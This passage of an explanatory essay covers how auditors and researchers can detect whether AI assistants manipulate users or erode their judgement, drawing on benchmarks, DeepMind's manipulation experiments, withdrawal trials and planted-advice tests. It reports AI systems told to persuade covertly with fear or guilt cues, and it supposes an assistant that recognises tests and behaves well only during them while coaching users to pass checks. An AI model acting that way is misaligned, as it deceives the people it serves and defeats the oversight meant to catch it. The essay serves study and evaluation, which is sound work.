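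*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a newer audit that covers more recent models and longer conversations. It tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six exchanges. Each conversation tested for one helpful or harmful behaviour. In the category of agency and purpose, models showed the helpful behaviour in 56.0% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful one in 43.9%. They did worse on learning and skills, at 45.9% and 16.3% respectively, and better on careers and finance, at 64.2% and 65.0%. In one typical failure, a model began with a recommendation when a user was weighing two job offers.

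Ordinary users wouldn't encounter these rates. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and was told to keep pushing and to change tactics if the model resisted. The project's own experts judged the pressure significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they sampled. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the conversations, and both models were also among the ten under test. Experts who reviewed a sample of the verdicts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases. If half of the disagreements were the judge's mistakes, it would be wrong about one time in twelve.

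An audit of this kind is useful to a developer because it can show that an assistant tends to take over decisions, but it can't show what happens to the people who use it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people that separately measured how often a model used manipulative cues and how far it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. A test with simulated users provides only the first measure, and a model that uses more manipulative cues isn't necessarily better at changing people's beliefs or behaviour.

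### Auditors with problems of their own

Ruth's sister may use the same assistant as Ruth. If it has taught them both that fund charges don't matter, the sister will see nothing odd in what Ruth buys. AI judges can also share mistakes, particularly when they were trained on similar data or by the same company. When two audits share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, as in the calculation above, where the second audit repeated the first one's errors.

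Records are incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. Ruth may talk to the assistant aloud while she drives, ask a second assistant for confirmation, or settle the matter over dinner. Xu and colleagues point out that harm from a long relationship with an AI often becomes visible only across many conversations, so detecting it requires months of transcripts.

Those transcripts may contain details of Ruth's debts, quarrels and health. Collecting them creates a new risk, because an insurer or an estranged relative might want to know that a classifier has labelled her easily led. Her consent doesn't entirely settle this, because the audit is meant to find out whether she can judge such requests. Xu and colleagues suggest limits that would reduce the harm. They propose that a system infer only what it needs to respond well, let its assessments expire, allow the user to contest them,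 and prefer reversible steps. These limits conflict with the need for months of records. One compromise is to keep results for groups of users and delete those for individuals.

Money can also bias an audit, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who finds too much. Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had been hiring the firms that audited their pollution. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. A pollution reading is easier to check than a verdict about agency, so an auditor who wanted to please an AI developer would have more room to do so.

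### When the auditor and the user disagree

Suppose a classifier flags Ruth, and she replies that nobody has manipulated her. Her denial gives an auditor little evidence either way, because people with eroded judgement often can't see the problem, and unaffected people also deny being manipulated. Suppose 95% of the unaffected users in the flagged group say that nothing is wrong. Even if every affected user said the same, Ruth's denial would raise the chance that she is affected only from 1.8% to 1.9%. If 80% of the affected users said it, her denial would lower the chance to 1.5%.

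Her denial is therefore weak evidence in either direction, and the reasons she gives for it matter more. If she explains that she chose the expensive fund because it excludes tobacco companies, the auditor has learned something the transcript may not contain. Xu and colleagues argue that, out of respect, a system should treat a person's account of her situation as evidence and not as a symptom. A doctor can contradict a stroke patient who says he has raised his arm, because both of them can look at the arm, but an auditor who has only a classifier's flag has no comparable evidence against her denial.

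The auditor's finding may still be a good reason to change the assistant. If thousands of conversations show that it leaves cheap funds out of its comparisons, the developer can make it include them. The developer can do this without knowing whether Ruth has lost her judgement, and she can still buy the expensive fund. If the finding is wrong, the change does little harm beyond giving users an extra line to read.

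Overriding Ruth, for example by blocking her purchase or telling her bank that she can't manage her money, requires much more. Someone would need strong evidence about her in particular, a serious harm to prevent, and no milder way to prevent it. If a bank acted on the classifier's flags alone, it would override 4,995 people who were able to decide for themselves, along with 90 who might not be.

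The developer could take intermediate steps, such as showing Ruth how its recommendations have changed, suggesting a waiting period before large purchases, or offering her an adviser independent of the company. English courts have taken a similar approach. In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), which concerned an elderly couple and a son who allegedly controlled them, the Court of Appeal confirmed that the High Court can protect adults who have mental capacity but can't decide freely because of someone else's pressure. The main aim of this protection was to let such people decide without the pressure, rather than to decide for them.

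Changing the system can also harm people. Xu and colleagues object to rules that remove warmth from every AI conversation, because some isolated users benefit from it and may move to less regulated products without it. An assistant that refused to recommend anything would frustrate the heart patient, who has good reason to ask for a decision. A developer therefore needs evidence that a change helps users overall, but doesn't have to prove that any one user is incompetent.

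### What the EU's ban requires someone to prove

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

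An assistant whose users noticed nothing draws no complaints, and a complaint proves little by itself. If Owen writes that his assistant manipulated him, he has reported a suspicion and perhaps described a technique. He can't observe what he would have decided without the assistant, and he may not know how the decision harmed him.

Each condition needs different evidence. Transcripts, design documents and tests of the system can reveal the technique. Auditors need some measure of people's decisions to show that the technique impaired their ability to decide, and a comparison with similar people who used another assistant to show that they would otherwise have chosen differently. Financial or medical records can establish the harm. The Act doesn't require the developer to have intended that harm, so internal emails about profits would help a case but aren't essential.

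The Act's requirement of significant harm is hard to meet in a case like Ruth's. If she keeps €40,000 in a fund that charges 1.5% a year instead of 0.2%, she loses €520 a year. A regulator might not consider that significant for one person, but the Act also covers harm to groups, and 10,000 such users would lose €5.2 million a year.

If Ruth's judgement eroded but her investments happened to do well, a regulator would find it even harder to apply the ban. It would have to argue that significant harm was reasonably likely anyway, or that the erosion was itself a significant harm. Either argument would require evidence of how she decides without the assistant's help.

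## What behavioural tests can detect

The most direct way to find out how Ruth decides without her assistant is to take it away and give her decisions to make. The result doesn't depend on how she rates her own judgement, so the test can detect erosion even if the assistant has left that rating unchanged.

The test still won't identify people with eroded judgement if they choose as well as everyone else. But a manipulator usually wants to change what people choose, so it will find it harder to keep their choices looking normal than to keep their opinions of themselves looking normal.

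### Before and after, and compared with whom

The simplest test subtracts a person's unaided score before she had the assistant ($T_0$) from her unaided score now ($T_1$). Ruth's score fell from 74% to 52%, a change of −22 percentage points. Each test had only fifty decisions, so the margin of error is about 18 points either way. She has probably got worse, but the decline could be anywhere from about 4 to 40 points.

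In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics got used to working with it. In late 2021 the clinics installed AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but it ran only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Before the AI was installed, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%).

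This is suggestive, but all four clinics got the AI, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics filled the vacant appointments from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, so the patients may have differed and the doctors may have been more rushed. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference to the result. The fall was largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest detection rates, which would be expected if those rates had been partly luck. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. The study collected no self-ratings, so it can't show whether the doctors noticed a decline.

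An unexposed control group helps with the missing comparison. If similar people without the assistant scored $C_0$ and $C_1$ at the same two times, the estimate becomes

$$(T_1 - T_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

Using the figures assumed earlier for similar people, the difference for Ruth is −22 − (−4), or −18 points. Random assignment makes the comparison much more reliable, because people who choose to use an assistant may differ from people who don't.

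*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a short experiment of this kind on reading comprehension. Of 168 participants, 85 had AI help until the last three problems, and 83 worked alone throughout. On those last three problems, the AI group solved 76% and the control group solved 89%. The AI group also skipped more problems, so some of the gap may reflect less willingness to try.

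*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a larger trial that found a wider gap between results with and without help. Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Their practice scores improved by 48%, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. Students who judged their progress by their practice scores would have been badly misled, even though no one had tried to manipulate them.

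### Taking the assistant away

When most people already use an assistant, researchers can ask a randomly chosen group of them to stop. In the best-known example, Allcott and colleagues (2020) recruited Facebook users willing to deactivate their accounts for about $100, and paid a random group of them to do so for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Compared with people who kept their accounts, those who deactivated them spent more time with friends and family, reported slightly higher well-being, held less polarised political views and knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook about a fifth less and put a lower price on it.

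The lower price suggests that some users had overvalued the service while using it. The loss of news knowledge shows that withdrawal removes a product's benefits along with its harms, so a test of Ruth's assistant has to separate the loss of a tool from the recovery of her judgement.

It can do this by testing everyone unaided. Suppose half of a group of users like Ruth stop for four weeks while the rest carry on, and then all of them make the fifty practice decisions alone. The effect of stopping is

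$$W = T_{\text{stopped}} - T_{\text{continued}}$$

If users who stop using the assistant for four weeks score 61% and those who keep using it score 52%, the break restored 9 percentage points. If the two groups score the same, the assistant may have done no damage, or the damage may take longer than four weeks to repair.

This design depends on people agreeing to stop, and the most dependent users may refuse. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem with software developers. In its 2025 trial, sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

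The slowdown finding is now out of date. In a follow-up with newer tools and 57 developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said that they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some developers chose not to take part, and one participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

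Bowley takes developers' refusals to work without AI as a sign that they have become too reliant on it to work alone. METR mostly attributes the refusals to higher expectations of what AI can do, and adds that it had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. A developer can refuse to work without AI and still have sound judgement. But the refusals are a serious problem for a test of judgement whatever the reason, because a withdrawal trial that loses its most attached users will probably underestimate the damage.

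In 2025, developers who knew their projects well thought they were working faster with AI tools when they were working more slowly. The finding that they misjudged their speed has outlasted the finding that they slowed down. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent using AI tools reported working three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the change in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier error. But that error concerned speed, and a developer can misjudge her speed and still judge advice well.

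### Planting wrong advice

None of these comparisons shows whether Ruth would notice if the assistant misled her. A researcher can find out by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones and recording which she follows. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that psychologists studied human advice in a similar way long before AI, with a "judge" who receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it.

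Suppose that before she relied on the assistant, Ruth followed 90% of good advice and 30% of bad. She now follows 97% and 85%. The measure of interest is the gap

$$G = P(\text{follows} \mid \text{good advice}) - P(\text{follows} \mid \text{bad advice})$$

| | Follows good advice | Follows bad advice | Gap | Agreement if 80% of advice is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 78% |
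| Now | 97% | 85% | 12 points | 95% |

In ordinary usage data, a developer would see only the last column. Agreement has risen from 78% to 95%, which could mean that Ruth has learned to trust a good adviser. But the gap shows that she now treats good and bad advice almost alike. Someone who followed all advice would agree 100% of the time and have a gap of zero. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) criticises agreement as a measure for the same reason, and adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

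Greater trust in the assistant alone would raise both of Ruth's percentages and could narrow the gap between them, even if she were as good as ever at telling good advice from bad. Psychologists have a standard way to separate trust from discrimination. They assume that each piece of advice gives her an impression of how sound it is, that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for good advice and one for bad, and that she follows any advice above some threshold. On her original figures, the curves are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. If she had only lowered her threshold until she followed 97% of good advice, she would now follow about 53% of bad advice. She follows 85%, so the curves are now only about 0.8 standard deviations apart and, on this model, her ability to discriminate has more than halved.

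Researchers often add a stage in which people answer before they see any advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a 2024 test of ways to improve reliance on language models, does this. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that follow, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed:

| First answer and advice | Keeps her answer | Takes the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, wrong advice | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
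| Wrong answer, right advice | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

One useful score comes from the top row alone:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{over-reliance}}$$

If Ruth gives the right answer twenty times, then sees wrong advice each time and keeps her answer three times, she scores 0.15. Because she answers before seeing the advice, this test shows that the advice changed her mind, whereas in the simpler test she might have chosen the bad fund anyway. But answering first also makes her think for herself, which she may never do at home, so her score could overstate how well she resists bad advice there.

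*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) adds a direct measure of self-assessment, the number of answers a person thinks she got right minus the number she actually got right. If Ruth guesses that 40 of her 50 practice decisions were sound when only 26 were, her score is +14. A developer could use this score to judge how far to trust her self-report on this subject, which the questionnaire alone can't show.

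### Lost skill and lost agency

Testing people without the assistant mainly measures their skill. Planting bad advice to see whether they follow it comes closer to measuring their judgement. For example, a driver who has followed a satnav for ten years may be unable to cross her own city without it. If she still refuses when it directs her into a river, she has lost a skill but can still question its directions.

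If Ruth's unaided score had fallen to 52% while her gap stayed at 60 points, the most likely explanation would be lack of practice, and she might reasonably accept that in exchange for the time she saves. The reverse pattern, in which she still scored 74% alone but accepted nearly all bad advice, would be more worrying in one respect, because she would be able to decide well but would not be using that ability when the assistant advised her.

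The two losses can't always be separated, because spotting bad advice also takes skill. Someone who has forgotten what a fund charge is can't object to a high one. To help tell the losses apart, researchers could also give Ruth equally bad recommendations from her assistant and from a leaflet supposedly written by a bank. If she rejects 65% of the leaflet's and 15% of the assistant's, she still has the skill but has stopped applying it to the assistant's advice, which fits the definition of eroded judgement. If she accepts both equally often, she may just know less about money than she used to.

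The doctors in the colonoscopy study may have become less skilled at finding adenomas. Nobody tested whether they would overrule the software when it was wrong, so the study provides no evidence that they lost agency.

### Consent and debriefing

Planting bad advice means deceiving Ruth, who trusts the assistant, so the researcher needs her permission first. She should know that some recommendations will be deliberately wrong, though not which ones or when, and that she can stop at any time and have her results deleted. An ethics committee independent of the developer should approve the plan. If possible, the researcher should ask Ruth before she starts using the assistant, when it can't yet have affected her judgement.

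The decisions must use practice money, because a company that slipped a bad fund into her real account to see whether she noticed would cause the kind of harm it claimed to measure. Afterwards the researcher should tell her which advice was wrong and why, check that she doesn't leave believing any of it, and show her how she did.

Asking for consent makes the test less accurate, because people who expect bad advice look harder for it. Leaving several weeks between Ruth's consent and the test would reduce this problem. Her 85% might then be close to her rate on an ordinary Thursday night.

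### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The largest experiments on whether AI manipulation changes behaviour come from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tested Gemini 3 Pro on people in the UK, the US and India, with studies on public policy, finance and health in each country. Independent academics chaired the company's review committee. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, so every participant finished with a video, written explanations and a compulsory quiz on what had really happened.

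Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their opinion again. One group read cards slanted towards one side. A second talked to an AI that had a covert goal of persuading them but was instructed not to deceive or invent facts. A third talked to an AI that had the same goal but was instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Participants could then spend part of a small bonus on their choice by donating to a campaign, investing in the strategy they had picked, or buying a trial of a supplement.

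| | Slanted cards | AI with a covert goal | AI also told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed sides** | | | |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| **Committed money** | | | |
| Public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The upper rows count only people who began on the opposite side. In finance, both versions of the AI changed far more minds than the cards did. Finance was also the only area where the differences in money were too large to attribute to chance. In health, the AI without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on British users would be a poor guide to an assistant's effect in India.

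More frequent manipulation was not reliably more successful. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative cue when it had instructions to use them and 8.8% when it didn't, yet about the same share of people changed their minds in both cases. Instructions to manipulate did affect some measures in finance and health. In the policy conversations, people changed their beliefs less often when the AI had appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it had maligned other groups or cast doubt on their sources of information. These correlations don't show that the cues caused the differences, since the AI may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

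Users' ratings predicted the AI's influence no better than the number of cues did. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the AI's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The average score was highest in finance, where the AI influenced participants most, at about 3.8, compared with about 3.6 in policy and 2.9 in health. More engaging conversations might explain both the higher ratings and the greater influence.

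The studies measure influence, which can come from good reasons. A participant who moved her money to the safer fund may have heard a sound argument for it, and neither fund was the wrong choice. Nobody followed participants for long enough to see whether their judgement changed. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company's own account of the work, King (2026) warns that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

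### Counting the options a person has left

A different approach looks at what people could do instead of what they choose. In information theory, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. It asks how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $A$ is the action and $S'$ is the situation that follows. $I$ is the mutual information between them, which measures in bits how much you learn about the result from knowing the action. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions. If Ruth can buy any of eight funds and each choice reliably leads to a different holding, her empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If the assistant removes four of the funds from her app, her empowerment falls to 2 bits.

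Now suppose the assistant removes none of the eight funds and Ruth buys whichever it recommends. Her empowerment is still 3 bits, because the formula counts the actions open to her regardless of how she chooses among them. Watching which funds she buys might not reveal her reliance on it either. If the assistant recommends each fund equally often, her purchases will look as varied as those of someone who chooses for herself, even though anyone who knew the recommendations could predict every one.

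*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, develops a measure for groups. It builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a question if they agree. The paper proposes tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them.

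If five trustees run a pension fund by majority vote, any three of them can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. If AI systems replace two trustees, only one of the ten coalitions is entirely human, and the three remaining people must be unanimous to outvote the AI systems. Moon and Boudreaux distinguish removing humans from adding AI systems with decision-making power. They also describe agenda control, a less visible way for AI to gain influence by shaping the options voters see. If software shows the five trustees only three of forty funds, they keep all their votes but lose most of their control over the decision. The worst case in the model is a single minimal coalition that decides everything.

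This measure can also miss manipulation. Suppose all five trustees see all forty funds, but the same assistant has convinced each of them that charges don't matter. Every coalition is human and nothing is missing from the agenda, yet the trustees still choose as the assistant intended. They would also satisfy any minimum number of humans, a requirement that Moon and Boudreaux recommend policymakers consider for high-stakes decisions.

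In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests that a fall in how often people override AI recommendations is another warning sign. With 80% of the assistant's advice good, Ruth's override rate fell from 22% to 5% as her judgement eroded. If her judgement had stayed the same and the assistant had improved until all its advice was good, the rate would still have fallen, to 10%. Without knowing which advice was bad, nobody can tell whether the assistant has improved or the user's judgement has worsened.

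### Where the tests fall short

Deferring to a good adviser can be rational, even for someone who no longer checks the advice. Suppose Ruth's decision is sound whenever she follows good advice or rejects bad advice. If 95% of the assistant's advice is good, she now decides soundly 93% of the time, compared with 89% when she was more discriminating. Deferring as she does now gives better results as long as more than about 89% of the advice is good. But the advice could get worse without her noticing. If half of it were bad, she would decide soundly 56% of the time, compared with 80% if she were still as discriminating as before. The heart patient takes a similar risk with her cardiologist, but medical boards and other doctors monitor him.

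Baselines are often missing because nobody thought to test people before they started using an assistant. Someone who has used one since school may never have developed the unaided skill that a baseline would measure. Researchers can compare users with similar people who don't use an assistant, but such people are becoming rare in some professions and may be unusual in other ways.

Many decisions also have no answer that a test can score as correct. A financial adviser can score a client's choice between two funds that differ only in their charges, but not her decision to retire early or lend her sister money. A manipulator that changed what the client cares about could therefore leave all her scorable answers correct. Randomising the recommendation, as DeepMind did, partly solves this problem. If the assistant tells half of a group of undecided users to retire early and the other half to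 keep working, and most people in each half do as it says, the recommendation is determining what many of them choose. This test doesn't require a view about which choice is right. But people who had sensibly decided to defer to the assistant would produce the same result, and few ethics committees would allow the experiment with real retirements.

A system may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. An assistant might likewise recognise fifty practice decisions in a row as a test and give scrupulous advice only until they ended. Testing Ruth without the assistant avoids this, but the assistant could still have prepared her, for example by teaching her to compare charges in practice questions while persuading her to overlook them in real purchases.

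### When three checks agree

Reports, audits and tests have different weaknesses, so together they should be more reliable than any one alone. Suppose 5% of users have eroded judgement. Each check clears 90% of users with intact judgement and wrongly clears 30% of those with eroded judgement. If one check clears Ruth, the chance that her judgement is eroded falls from 5% to 1.7%. If all three clear her and their errors are unrelated, it falls to 0.2%.

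Now suppose that for a fifth of eroded users, the manipulator can defeat all three checks. It has left their self-assessments alone, their relatives use the same assistant, and it has coached them for the test. For the other eroded users, each check misses 12.5%, independently of the rest. Each check still misses 30% of eroded users overall, so a researcher who validated them one at a time would notice nothing wrong. But after three clear results, the chance that Ruth's judgement is eroded is now 1.4%, barely lower than after one. The second and third checks add little because most eroded users who pass the first are those for whom the manipulator can defeat all three.

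Disagreement between a questionnaire and a behavioural test can be more informative than agreement. Ruth's questionnaire score rose while her gap fell by 48 points, and the fall did not obviously benefit the assistant. Lack of practice or a badly written test could still explain the fall, but a researcher can investigate both.

For agreement to count as evidence, the researcher needs checks that the assistant can't influence. It can't influence a baseline measured before Ruth started using it, or the scores of people who have never used it. Her fifty practice decisions are harder to protect, because someone has to write them without the assistant's help, and the financial adviser has to mark them without asking it for the answers.
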